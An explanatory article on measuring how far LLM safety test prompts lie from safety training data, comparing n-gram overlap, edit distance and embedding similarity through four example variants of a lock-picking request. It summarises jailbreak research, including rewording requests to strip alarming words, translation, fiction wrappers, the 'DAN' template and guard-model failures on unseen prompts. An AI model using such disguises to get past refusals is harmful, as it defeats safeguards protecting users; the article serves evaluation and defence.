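# Measuring how far a safety test set lies from the safety training data

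## What does it mean for a safety test to be far from the training data?

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse harmful requests. They use a limited set of examples, then test the model on other harmful requests. Some of these tests are meant to be "out-of-distribution" (OOD), or unlike the training data, to find out whether the model has learned something general about harm or only a habit that holds in familiar cases. To judge how unlike the training data a test is, researchers need a way to measure the distance between a test prompt and a body of training text, and they use several quite different distance measures.

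### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, and picks up language and knowledge by doing so. In post-training, which is all later training, it learns to follow instructions and to behave as its developer wants.

Most companies publish little about either stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released all the data for a family of models, so we can see how much went into each part of training. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A further 100 billion went into "midtraining", on text chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and another 50 or 100 billion taught the models to handle long documents. Post-training then had three steps. The model imitated example replies (supervised fine-tuning), learned from pairs of a better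 and a worse reply (direct preference optimisation), and practised on prompts with a reward for good answers (reinforcement learning). The stages overlap somewhat, because the Olmo team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) moves safety training into midtraining too.

Safety training data are the part of the post-training data that teaches a model which requests to refuse and how. One public example belongs to Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe that Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, applied to 150 small models. Its safety data enter during supervised fine-tuning and come from three datasets:

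- WildGuardMix has 92,000 labelled examples in 13 categories of risk, according to Ai2, the research institute that built it.
- WildJailbreak has 262,000 training examples. Some are direct harmful requests and some disguise the request. Others are harmless prompts that merely resemble harmful ones.
- CoCoNot covers cases where the right decision depends on context, as *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes it.

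A refusal is a reply in which the model declines the user's request. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it learned to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes this more formally as an attacker submitting a modified prompt P′ to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt P. A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, and a developer can place it in front of the main model to block what it flags.

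The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. This rate depends on how replies are counted. *Safety Mid-Training* uses two rules. The first counts a reply as safe if it refuses, redirects or is too vague to help. The second requires an explicit refusal that also withholds the content, so a vague reply that never openly declines would pass the first rule and fail the second. The number of attempts also matters. Chang and colleagues drew 20 replies to each prompt and took the share that a guard model did not label as refusals. If a model complies in one of every 20 replies to each request, its average rate is 5%, but an evaluator who counts a request as broken after a single compliance would report 100%.

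### Why distance matters

A model can pass a refusal test because it has learned to recognise harmful aims, or because it has learned to refuse prompts with certain words and sentence structures. If the test prompts share those words and structures with the safety training data, both kinds of model get the same high score, and only a different kind of prompt can distinguish them. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) reworded the requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, to remove overtly alarming words while keeping the intent. The mean attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%.

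Guard models have the same weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on prompts from published datasets and on 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, although a small loss can also come from a modest score on the public prompts. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop. The cause is less clear, because many of the new prompts posed as corporate or academic work and so differ from the public ones in style and perhaps in difficulty. Young also grouped prompts by source and did not measure how far the new ones were from the public ones or from any training data.

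*GuardNet* (2026) reports a starker case. An existing attack detector with 184 million parameters had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) On 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a benchmark published after the detector's release, its F1 was 0.000. Memorisation is a plausible reason for the drop. But these 200 prompts are plain requests, harmful and harmless, without the trickery that such a detector learns to detect, so part of the drop may come from the change of task.

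Researchers also apply the OOD label to much smaller changes than these. The OOD test in *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on refusals of political requests, contains 1,539 pairs of prompts. They came from the same program as the ordinary test set, but from an earlier version that did not control prompt length. The paper discloses this and describes the comparison as transfer to a variant construction. But a reader who sees only "OOD" in a results table cannot tell whether the test prompts differ in subject, style or length.

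### Four prompts about a lock

A small example makes the difficulty easier to see. Suppose the safety training data contain one prompt, with a refusal as its reply:

"How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?"

An evaluator then tries four others:

- **A:** "What is a way to get through a locked door that belongs to the person next door?"
- **B:** "How do I pick the lock on my own door?"
- **C:** the training prompt, translated into Swahili.
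- **D:** the training prompt, word for word, inside a long piece of fiction.

Which of them is furthest from the training prompt?

Someone comparing the wording will probably choose C as the farthest, since it shares hardly a word with the original, and B as the closest, since only one word in ten differs. Comparing what the user wants reverses that order. C makes exactly the same request as the training prompt, while the one changed word in B makes the request harmless, so the right reply is an answer instead of a refusal. Evaluators write prompts like B on purpose. One of the test sets in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* consists of harmless requests that contain alarming words, and a model that refuses them makes a mistake known as over-refusal.

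D could also be considered far from the training prompt, because it is several pages of story rather than a ten-word question, and most of it has nothing to do with locks. Yet D is the only one of the four that contains the whole training prompt, so a search for copied text would flag it.

A is slightly broader than the original, though it looks like a plain paraphrase. Any way through the door would answer it, including ringing the bell. Whether the two count as the same request depends on how finely one divides requests.

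Asking which prompt is most likely to get past the model doesn't help either, because a prompt can succeed without being far from the safety data. Wei and colleagues list translation among the ways to disguise a request, though they also cite claims that safety training carries over between languages. They discuss role play as well, and attribute the success of one well-known example largely to the model having learned to follow instructions and to continue a text the way it began, both of which conflict with refusing. If D works for that reason, it would work even on a model whose safety data were full of stories.

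### The four choices behind any distance

Each of those answers rests on decisions that the question left open. In one common form, the distance of a single test prompt *t* from a reference set *R*, the collection of texts from which one measures, is

D(*t*) = the smallest value of *d*(*f*(*t*), *f*(*r*)) over all *r* in *R*.

Here *f* turns a text into something comparable, such as a list of words or a vector, and *d* measures the distance between two of these. To compute the nearest-neighbour distance, an evaluator has to choose the reference set, which part of the text to give *f*, and *f* itself with a suitable *d*. The evaluator must also decide how to combine the individual distances into one number for the whole test.

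**The reference set.** The lock example used a reference set of one prompt. The distances could be quite different if measured against all of Tülu 3's safety data, because WildJailbreak contains some disguised requests that may resemble D and some harmless lookalikes that may resemble B. Adding texts to *R* can shrink the nearest-neighbour distance but never increase it, so a test will tend to look less novel against a large safety dataset than against a small one. The order of the prompts might even reverse if measured against the pretraining data, since a prompt can be new to safety training but familiar from pretraining.

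Published studies disagree about whether the same prompts count as unseen. Young treats JailbreakBench's 200 requests as public, and therefore possibly familiar to the guard models, while *GuardNet* treats its 200 prompts from JailbreakBench as unseen. Both can be right because the studies tested different classifiers with different training data. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) examines scores that rate a reply's safety by its closeness to known examples, and the first piece of advice in its conclusion is to "declare the reference."

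Safety training data usually pair a prompt with a reply, and an evaluator may compare prompts alone or prompts with replies. The choice matters more here than for most kinds of text. *When Safety Becomes an Outlier* (2026) describes refusals as nearly independent of the prompt, with a model giving much the same apology whether the request concerns locks or explosives. Including the replies therefore makes two refused requests on unrelated subjects look closer, because they share much of their wording. It has the opposite effect on test prompt B, which differs from the training prompt by one word but looks much farther away when B is paired with a helpful answer and the training prompt with a refusal.

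Measuring distance using replies from the model under test can also be misleading. A refusal resembles the refusals in the training data, so its distance is small, while a reply that complies has a large distance. Large distances would then seem to predict failures, even though they were computed from the failures themselves.

Even when comparing only prompts, the evaluator has to decide where the prompt starts and stops. For D, the evaluator could compare the entire story or only the request in it, and the distance is zero if only the request is compared.

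The simplest way to represent the texts for comparison is as words or runs of consecutive words, called n-grams. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) compared its training data with two safety tests this way. Single words and short runs overlapped noticeably, as they do in almost any two English texts, but the training data shared no ten-word runs with either test. The same two collections can therefore look related or unrelated depending on the run length. The absence of long shared runs is good evidence against copying, but the training data could still contain the same requests in other words.

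Another option is to compare embeddings, which are vectors that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. This should place A near the training prompt, and C too if the embedding model handles Swahili. B may also remain very near, because it is about the same act on the same kind of object. A third option is to use the tested model's own internal vectors, called activations. These depend on what that model has learned to tell apart, so the same prompt can be nearer for one model than for another.

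A test's distance from the training data depends on how an evaluator combines the distances of its hundreds or thousands of prompts. For example, a test might have 90 prompts that are exact copies of training prompts, at distance 0, and ten that lie at distance 1. The mean distance is then 0.1, the median is 0 and the maximum is 1. The evaluator could also report the share of prompts with a close match in the training data, often called coverage, which is 90% but requires a threshold for "close". The mean is the least useful figure here, because a set of 100 prompts that all lie at distance 0.1 would have the same mean and contain no copies.

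The same choice arises for the reference set. The formula above uses only the distance to the nearest training example, but an evaluator could instead average the distances to all of them. Suppose the safety data contains the lock prompt and 10,000 requests about malware. A test prompt that copies the lock prompt exactly is at distance 0 under the first method. Averaging would place it far away because almost all the training examples are about malware, so a prompt the model saw in training would be counted as new.

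## What does word overlap catch, and what does it miss?

Developers have long used programs that search for shared wording to decontaminate training data, which means removing test questions from it so that a model can't score well just by having seen them. The same programs can measure how much a safety test's wording differs from that of the safety training data.

### From exact match to edit distance

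The strictest measure is exact match. Two prompts match if they are identical, usually after a program standardizes capitalization and spacing. This finds only copies, so it misses lock prompt B, which differs from the training prompt by one word.

N-gram overlap also catches partial matches. A program lists every n-gram in each text and looks for any that both texts contain. With three-word n-grams (trigrams), the training prompt ("How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?") gives eight, from "how do I" to "my neighbour's door". Prompt B ("How do I pick the lock on my own door?") also gives eight. The first six are the same in both prompts, and the last two differ because they contain the changed word.

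Jaccard similarity turns such a count into a score. If *X* and *Y* are the sets of n-grams in two texts, then

J(*X*, *Y*) = (number of n-grams in both) / (number of distinct n-grams in either).

The two lock prompts have ten distinct trigrams between them and share six, so J = 0.6. Computing this for every pair of test prompt and training text is slow, so programs often estimate it with MinHash. A random function assigns a number to each n-gram, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so the program repeats this with many functions and counts how often the smallest numbers match. The pipeline in *What Should We Remove?* (2026), a study of decontamination, uses 128 functions.

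These counts treat "lock on my" and "pick the lock" as equally informative. TF-IDF weighting (term frequency times inverse document frequency) gives rare words more influence. A word's weight in a text is the number of times it occurs there, multiplied by log(*N*/*m*), where *N* is the number of texts in the collection and *m* is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 100,000 prompts, a word that occurs in every prompt has weight 0, while a word that occurs in only ten has a weight of about 9.2 in a prompt that uses it once. BM25, a formula common in search engines, builds on this so that each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the last, and it adjusts for document length. Ettinger and colleagues used similar weights for whole n-grams when they cleaned Olmo 3's data, so sharing a rare phrase counts for more than sharing a stock one.

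An evaluator can use the test prompt as a BM25 search query and read the training texts that score highest. This might find the training prompt for paraphrase A ("What is a way to get through a locked door that belongs to the person next door?"). Both mention a door, and a search engine that strips word endings would also match "locked" with "lock". But it would rank many other prompts about locked doors just as high, so someone still has to read the results.

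Levenshtein distance, also called edit distance, works on characters. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The normalised similarity is

1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer text).

Turning "neighbour's" into "own" takes ten edits, and the training prompt has 46 characters, so prompt B's similarity is 1 − 10/46, or about 0.78. Prompt A has 80 characters. The difference in length alone requires at least 34 edits, so A's similarity can't exceed 0.58, whatever words it uses.

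### Where the 8-gram and 13-gram tests came from

In 2019, OpenAI's researchers searched the training text of their model GPT-2 for 8-grams (runs of eight words) from common language tests. For its successor, GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used 13-grams, as described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They lowercased the text, stripped the punctuation and looked for any run of 13 words that occurred in both a test and the training data. Before training, they cut each match out of the training document, along with a 200-character window around it, and dropped any document that this split into more than ten pieces.

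They also ignored any 13-gram that matched more than ten training documents, because most of these were legal boilerplate or common phrases. This rule suits exam questions better than safety tests. A jailbreak copied widely across the web could also match more than ten documents, and the filter would then leave it in.

A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much, so Brown and colleagues measured the remaining overlap after training. They looked for runs of consecutive words that appeared in both the test and the training data, and set the run length for each test according to how long its items were. The minimum was 8 words for most tests, because shorter runs often match by chance, and the maximum was 13, to save computing time. They did not choose either limit to identify when two texts amount to the same question.

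This second check labelled a test item "dirty" if it had even one shared run, which produced many false alarms. It labelled more than 90% of DROP, a reading test, as dirty, but the matching training documents contained only the passages, not the questions or answers.

Later projects kept the run lengths but often required more overlap. *Tulu 3* (2024) compares only prompts, since developers often regenerate the replies. It flags a test prompt if more than half of its tokens lie in 8-grams shared with a single training prompt. Decontamination against Tülu 3's safety tests removed 0.7% of WildJailbreak, 1.1% of WildGuardMix and 5.4% of a set of real conversations with GPT-4. The share may be highest for the real conversations because users had pasted in well-known jailbreaks that the tests also contain. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) labels a text dirty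 only when at least 80% of its tokens overlap.

Some evidence favours the shorter run. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared runs of 8, 10, 13 and 20 on several models and benchmarks. In almost every case, 8-grams found items that the longer runs missed, and contamination appeared to have improved the models' performance on those items. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a recent family of open models, also uses 8-grams.

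### The lock prompts under these filters

The table shows three of these measures for all four lock prompts, calculated on words rather than tokens. D, the training prompt inside a piece of fiction, is assumed to be 2,000 words long in total.

| Test prompt | Trigram Jaccard | Shared 8-grams | Share of the test prompt's words in shared 8-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the paraphrase | 0 | 0 | 0% |
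| B, "my own door" | 0.6 | 1 | 80% |
| C, the Swahili translation | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| D, inside a story | about 0.004 | 3 | 0.5% |

B shares one 8-gram with the training prompt, "how do I pick the lock on my", which covers eight of B's ten words. Tülu 3's rule therefore flags B, and so would an 80% threshold, although B is harmless. A is a harmful paraphrase of the training prompt, but it shares no two consecutive words with it, so word overlap treats A as new. An evaluator who dropped every flagged prompt would lose B, a useful check for over-refusal, and keep A as an example of an unfamiliar request.

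Safety tests contain many pairs like this one. *XSTest* (2023), a test of over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and each unsafe prompt is a safe one changed as little as possible. If one prompt of such a pair were in the training data and the other in the test, they would look close by word overlap even though they require opposite replies. When Chang and colleagues applied Tülu 3's 8-gram rule to jailbreak tests, it also matched some short harmful prompts to harmless ones.

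A search for any shared 8-gram flags D, but Tülu 3's rule doesn't, because only ten of D's 2,000 words match. An evaluator can also compute the share of the *training* prompt's words that occur in the test prompt, which is 100% for D. This share is more useful for finding old requests wrapped in new text, and both shares are easy to compute.

A 13-gram filter would miss all four prompts, and even an exact copy, because the training prompt has only ten words. This is a serious limitation for safety tests, where many prompts are short. Every prompt in XSTest, for example, is a single sentence. The filter in *MixtureVitae* (2025), an open pretraining dataset, also removes common words such as "the" before it forms its 13-grams, so a prompt must have at least thirteen words left to produce one. Adding an exact-match check would catch a copy of the lock prompt, but not a version with one word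 changed.

None of these filters can catch C, and *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its scan misses translated or paraphrased items. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a project that translated English training text into 36 languages, avoided part of the problem by filtering the English text before translating it. An evaluator with a multilingual safety test could translate the prompts into English first. This would probably help with short n-grams, but a translation rarely reproduces eight consecutive words of the original.

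How many paraphrases get through will vary by subject. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that no single standard method removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates of programming problems they had located by embedding search.

### Edit distance against embeddings on longer texts

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, compared string matching with embeddings on texts that were mostly longer than the lock prompts. To measure how much of its post-training data a model reproduces, they gave OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the generation before Olmo 3, only the opening markers of a chat and let it continue. Models first see these markers in post-training, so this tends to produce text like the post-training data. The researchers then searched OLMo 2's 939,000 supervised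 fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each generated text.

Barbero and colleagues first used edit distance to look for memorised training examples in 100,000 generated texts. They counted a text as memorised if its normalised Levenshtein similarity to some training example was above 0.9, a threshold they took from Google's report on Gemini 2.5. By that standard, memorisation looked negligible. They also generated a million texts and compared their embeddings with those of the training examples, using Google's gemini-embedding-001 and a threshold of 0.95. Far more texts passed this threshold. They estimate that string matching undercounts memorisation by at least a factor of ten.

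For example, in one of their pairs, the model wrote a multiple-choice arithmetic question that was also in the training data, with the same calculation, the same correct answer and nearly the same explanation. But the wrong answer options had different numbers, and some labels had changed. The embedding similarity was 0.986, while the Levenshtein similarity was only 0.699, well below the threshold.

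In another pair, the model reproduced a question about a bank loan almost word for word and then gave only the answer, while the training example continued with five answer options and the working. The embedding similarity was 0.97, but the extra text lowered the Levenshtein similarity to 0.43. Longer generated texts also had consistently lower Levenshtein scores, so a fixed threshold is harder for them to pass.

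A lower threshold probably wouldn't fix this, because edit distance can also rank the wrong text first. In one case, the model generated a question about whether petrol or water puts out a fire, and the training data contained the same question in other words. Yet the closest match by edit distance was a question about putting an elephant on a cupboard, which had a similar layout. It scored 0.59, higher than the 0.43 for the loan question, so any threshold low enough to accept the loan question would also accept the elephant question.

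The factor of ten depends on where Barbero and colleagues set the thresholds and on what they count as the same text. They chose the 0.95 threshold for embedding similarity by reading examples at different scores, and it is not comparable to the 0.9 threshold on the other scale. Questions about two different songs still had an embedding similarity of 0.75. Some pairs above 0.95 are also different questions. In one, a girl is 54 inches tall in the generated problem and 55 inches in the training example, so the answers differ. Barbero and colleagues deliberately count repeated patterns and templates as memorisation, which is reasonable for their purpose, but someone looking only for repeated questions would get a smaller factor.

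They also trained a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 of the generated texts. On most benchmarks it came close to a model trained on the original data, although its score for following precise instructions fell from 66% to 50%. So the generated texts were useful for training even though string matching found almost no copies among them. Texts that were merely of the same kind as the original data would also be useful, so this result is weaker evidence of memorisation than the matched pairs.

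The examples that Barbero and colleagues print are mostly maths problems and quiz questions, so the size of the undercount may be different for harmful requests, but the cause would be the same. Edit distance counts every character equally. It therefore penalises trivial changes to answer options, while changing "neighbour's" to "own" adds little to the distance even though it turns a harmful request into a harmless one.

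### What word overlap is good for

Despite these problems, word overlap is usually the first thing to check, partly because it takes little computation. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) ran a 13-gram search through 630 million rows of training text and removed 0.13% of them. The researchers then retrained their models to see whether contamination explained why their method for selecting training text beat random selection. The method's advantage shrank from 4.13 to 3.40 percentage points. They conclude that contamination does not explain the advantage, which is convincing for long copied passages but not for reworded test questions.

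The results are also easy to check. A program can print the shared words beside the two texts, so a reader can see whether the match is a copied request or a stock phrase. Anyone with the same data, n-gram length and text-cleaning rules will get the same matches. An embedding score doesn't show why two texts matched, and it changes with the embedding model. Tülu 3 tried both approaches and preferred n-grams, because embeddings made it difficult to tell a paraphrase from a text on a similar subject. N-grams still found trivial variants, such as maths problems that differed only in their numbers.

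Word overlap is particularly good at finding shared jailbreak templates, because people often copy a successful jailbreak and change a few details, leaving long stretches of identical text. *Do Anything Now* (2023) studied 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. It linked any two prompts with a Levenshtein similarity above 0.5 and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into 131 groups. One of the largest groups contained the original "DAN" prompt, which tells ChatGPT to play a character that can "do anything now", and its close variants. In the same study, embeddings were less helpful for telling jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, because most of the jailbreaks lay close to harmless role-play requests.

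Word overlap can miss a new request inside a long, familiar template. Suppose a test prompt consists of a 490-word template from the training data and a ten-word request that the model has never seen. About 98% of its words match, so nearly any overlap rule will classify it as familiar. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes using a language model to split each jailbreak into its template and its "payload", the harmful request. An evaluator could then measure the overlap of each part separately and report, for example, that a test uses familiar templates with new requests.

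Some decontamination tools now combine lexical measures with embeddings. According to *Optimsyn* (2026), the Tülu toolkit can search for exact phrases, shared n-grams or nearby embeddings. The pipeline in *What Should We Remove?* runs exact matching, 8-gram and 13-gram overlap, MinHash and an embedding search on the same data. A language model then classifies some of the candidate pairs as the same problem, one problem that includes the other, a variant, or a different problem. In the lock example, the lexical steps would find B and the embedding search might find A, but the language model would still have to identify A as the only request for a way through someone else's door.

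## How is distance measured with sentence embeddings, and when does it mislead?

Paraphrase A shares no two consecutive words with the lock prompt in the training data, so matching the two requires a measure that compares meanings instead of words. The usual tool is an encoder, a model that turns a text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, typically several hundred or a few thousand.

### How an encoder learns what is similar

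Most encoders learn from pairs of related texts. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, describe the common method, contrastive learning. The encoder receives a batch of sentences, each with a partner of related meaning, and training pulls each sentence towards its own partner and away from everyone else's. If *h*ᵢ is the embedding of sentence *i* and *h*ᵢ⁺ that of its partner, the training loss for the sentence is

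−log [ exp(cos(*h*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ⁺)/τ) ].

The sum runs over all the partners in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how heavily the loss penalises the closest wrong ones. The cosine similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v* is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (length of *u* × length of *v*).

An encoder's measure of similarity depends on the sentence pairs it was trained on. One version of SimCSE trains the encoder to place a sentence close to one that must be true if the first is true, and far from one that must be false. Neither kind of pair trains the encoder to detect whether two requests deserve the same reply.

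### From thousands of cosines to one score

To measure how far a test prompt is from the safety training data, an evaluator embeds the test prompt and every prompt in the reference set, then scales each embedding to length 1. The dot product of two such embeddings is their cosine similarity, so multiplying the matrix of reference embeddings by the test embedding gives every similarity at once. Barbero and colleagues searched OLMo 2's post-training data this way. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity.

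With 10,000 reference prompts, this produces 10,000 cosines. Three common summaries are the maximum, the mean of the *k* highest and the mean of all of them. The earlier example with 10,000 malware requests showed that averaging all the cosines can make a copied prompt look new. Averaging them all can even reverse a ranking. Suppose one test prompt nearly copies a training prompt. Its cosine is 0.95 with that prompt, 0.30 with the next nine and 0.10 with the other 9,990. A second test prompt has no close match but is about a fairly common subject. Its cosine is 0.30 with its ten nearest neighbours and 0.12 with the rest.

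| Summary | Near-copy of a training prompt | No close match |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Mean of the 10 nearest | 0.365 | 0.30 |
| Mean over all 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.120 |

The near-copy is the less familiar of the two when similarity is averaged over all reference embeddings. This is because averaging a test embedding's dot products with every reference embedding gives the same number as taking its dot product with the average reference embedding. The mean over all therefore measures only how close a prompt is to the centre of the training data.

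The maximum similarity works best for finding duplicates, but it depends on a single match, which may be a fluke. The mean similarity to the *k* nearest training examples is steadier and shows whether a prompt lies in a well-covered area, but a large *k* brings back the problem in the table. Even *k* = 10 reduces the near-copy's lead from 0.65 to 0.065.

### Why a cosine of 0.8 can mean almost anything

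A cosine of 0.8 between a test prompt and its nearest training prompt can be high for one encoder and near average for another. In *Safe-Embed*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) took 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts from a safety dataset, shuffled them, split them in half, and compared each prompt in one half with each prompt in the other. The average cosine of these random pairs was 0.09 with the encoder SBERT-all and 0.72 with ST5-Base. With ST5-Base, then, 0.8 is only a little above the average for a random pair.

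*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six widely used encoders with human ratings of the same sentence pairs. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at least 0.8 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The share of pairs that met a cosine threshold of 0.8 was 17.5% with one encoder and 84.5% with another. Two studies using different encoders could therefore apply "cosine above 0.8" to the same prompts and reach opposite conclusions about whether a test is new.

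The scores differ because many encoders produce embeddings that all point in roughly the same direction. Such an encoder can still rank pairs well. For example, e5-base gave 82.6% of Tacheny's pairs a cosine of at least 0.8, but its ranking agreed with the human ratings slightly better than the other five encoders' rankings did, so its scores only need rescaling.

Some models have a worse problem, which rescaling can't fix. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found that GPT-2 puts 41% of the variation among its embeddings into a single coordinate. Two random sentences have an average cosine of 0.996, and that coordinate hides most of the differences between them. Across nine encoders with similarly concentrated variation, comparing the rank order of the coordinates instead of taking the cosine raised the correlation with human labels by 0.053.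 Removing the ten dominant directions also helped. On ten encoders with well-spread variation, no other measure beat cosine by a useful margin. The nine were mostly language models with no training for similarity, so an evaluator who uses an encoder trained for similarity can usually keep cosine and focus on the scale.

### Calibrating the scores

Kim and colleagues put their encoders on a common scale with a simple formula from earlier work:

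normalised similarity = (cosine − mean cosine of random pairs) / (1 − mean cosine of random pairs).

Random pairs now average 0, and identical texts still score 1. With SBERT-all, a raw cosine of 0.80 becomes (0.80 − 0.09)/0.91, or about 0.78. With ST5-Base, it becomes (0.80 − 0.72)/0.28, or about 0.29. The random pairs should come from the same kind of text as the test, as they did here, because two random safety prompts are probably more alike than two random sentences from an encyclopaedia.

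This correction is not enough, because a nearest neighbour is the best of thousands of candidates and will nearly always score well above a random pair, even for a prompt on a new subject. The evaluator wants to know how close the nearest neighbour would be if the test prompt came from the same source as the training data. They can estimate this by holding out some of the training data and measuring how close each held-out prompt is to its nearest neighbour in the rest.

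For example, suppose there are 20,000 training prompts and the evaluator sets 1,000 aside, leaving 19,000 as the reference set. The evaluator finds the nearest neighbour of each held-out prompt and of each test prompt, with these invented results:

| | Held-out training prompts | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Median cosine with nearest neighbour | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Share below 0.60 | 5% | 30% |

If random pairs average 0.09, the test set's median similarity of 0.66 normalises to about 0.63, which sounds fairly close even though 30% of the test prompts have no match of at least 0.60. That is six times the 5% rate among held-out training prompts. Calling the whole test set out-of-distribution would still be an exaggeration, because the other 70% do have such a match. The same method gives a 5% cut-off for any encoder, whatever the range of its raw scores.

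Safety datasets often contain several versions of one request. If the evaluator holds out one version and leaves the others in the reference set, the held-out prompt will have an extremely close neighbour, and almost any outside test set will look far away by comparison. Holding out whole groups of related prompts avoids this.

Tacheny calibrated against human judgement instead, by fitting an increasing curve for each encoder that converts its cosines into human ratings. Before calibration, people had also rated at least 0.8 between 29% and 73% of the pairs that scored above 0.8, depending on the encoder. After calibration, that share was between 79% and 86% for all six encoders. But the calibrated values no longer matched human ratings on two other datasets, probably because the raters there had different instructions. An evaluator who wants a score for "the same harmful request" would need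 people to rate pairs of harmful requests by that standard.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Calibration does not change which prompts an encoder ranks as closest to each other, and for safety tests that ranking can be wrong. Kim and colleagues tested eleven encoders on XSTest's pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. They wrote 50 unsafe prompts for safe ones that had no counterpart in the original test.

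Encoders separated some kinds of pair better than others. Normalised similarity averaged 0.36 for figures of speech and 0.42 for words with two meanings, so the encoders often separated a violent use of a word from a harmless one. The average was 0.59 for pairs that differ in context, such as stealing a car in a video game and stealing a car. It was highest, at 0.64, for questions about history. Most of the encoders barely separated a question about why Hitler attacked Poland from one about why he was right to attack it.

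The lock prompts most resemble the pairs that differ in their target, since B only changes whose door it is. Those pairs averaged 0.49, which corresponds to a raw cosine of about 0.54 with SBERT-all and 0.86 with ST5-Base. An evaluator who reads raw scores could therefore call the same kind of pair distant or nearly identical, depending on the model. B is probably closer to the training prompt than this average suggests, because nine of its ten words are the same and both prompts are about picking a door lock.

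A should also lie fairly near the training prompt, but it doesn't explicitly mention picking or a neighbour, so many encoders would probably still place B closer. If so, any similarity threshold low enough to catch the harmful paraphrase would also catch the harmless lookalike. Kim and colleagues measured only lookalikes, not paraphrases, so their results don't show how often this happens.

They also estimated how close a harmless prompt can get to a harmful one. For each of 939 unsafe prompts, they asked GPT-4 to write five safe versions with small changes, and kept the one most similar to the original. Those similarities averaged between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the encoder. True minimal changes might score higher, because GPT-4 sometimes changed the prompt a lot. For example, it turned a question about causing a person the most pain into one about helping someone in pain feel better.

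Training on contradictions did not solve the problem. The version of SimCSE trained on true and false partners had the highest similarity of all eleven encoders, 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the version trained without them. Size helped somewhat, with similarity in the ST5 family falling from 0.68 for the smallest encoder to 0.60 for the largest. All eleven encoders date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but a high rank on a general leaderboard does not guarantee this. Two encoders that led such leaderboards at the time were worse than ST5-Base at grouping unsafe prompts by type of harm.

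An evaluator can work around part of this problem by searching the harmful requests and the harmless lookalikes in the training data separately. The two searches show whether a test prompt lies near prompts that the model learned to refuse, prompts that it learned to answer, or both. A prompt near both may be a harder test than an evaluator would expect from its small distance.

### Long wrappers, other languages and encoded text

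Kim and colleagues used only short, simple English prompts. Jailbreaks are often long, and an encoder compresses each text into one vector, whether it contains ten words or 2,000.

The text around a relevant sentence weakens that sentence's influence on a text's embedding. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that encoders used for search scored a sentence that answers a query higher on its own than when it was followed by the rest of its document. The beginning of a text also tends to influence the embedding more than later parts do. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared whole passages with their own parts. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the average cosine similarity on one collection was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) found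 the same bias toward the opening, though it was weaker in English and Chinese than in other languages.

The embedding of prompt D, the lock request inside a story, will therefore mostly reflect the story. Its nearest neighbours will probably be other fiction, and its distance to the lock prompt will be larger if the request comes near the end of the text than if it comes at the start. Many older encoders also ignore everything after the first 512 tokens or so, so a request after that point has no effect on the embedding.

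Embedding distance can also be too small. As with word overlap, two prompts that share a long wrapper will look almost identical even if the requests inside differ. Embeddings of long texts also tend to be more alike, although *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) points out that length is not the only cause, since the effect varies among texts of equal length depending on how their meaning develops.

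A sensible remedy is to split a long prompt into passages, embed each one, and keep the highest cosine of any passage. This would find the lock request in D wherever it is. But more passages mean more chances of a high score, so the evaluator has to split the held-out training prompts the same way before comparing.

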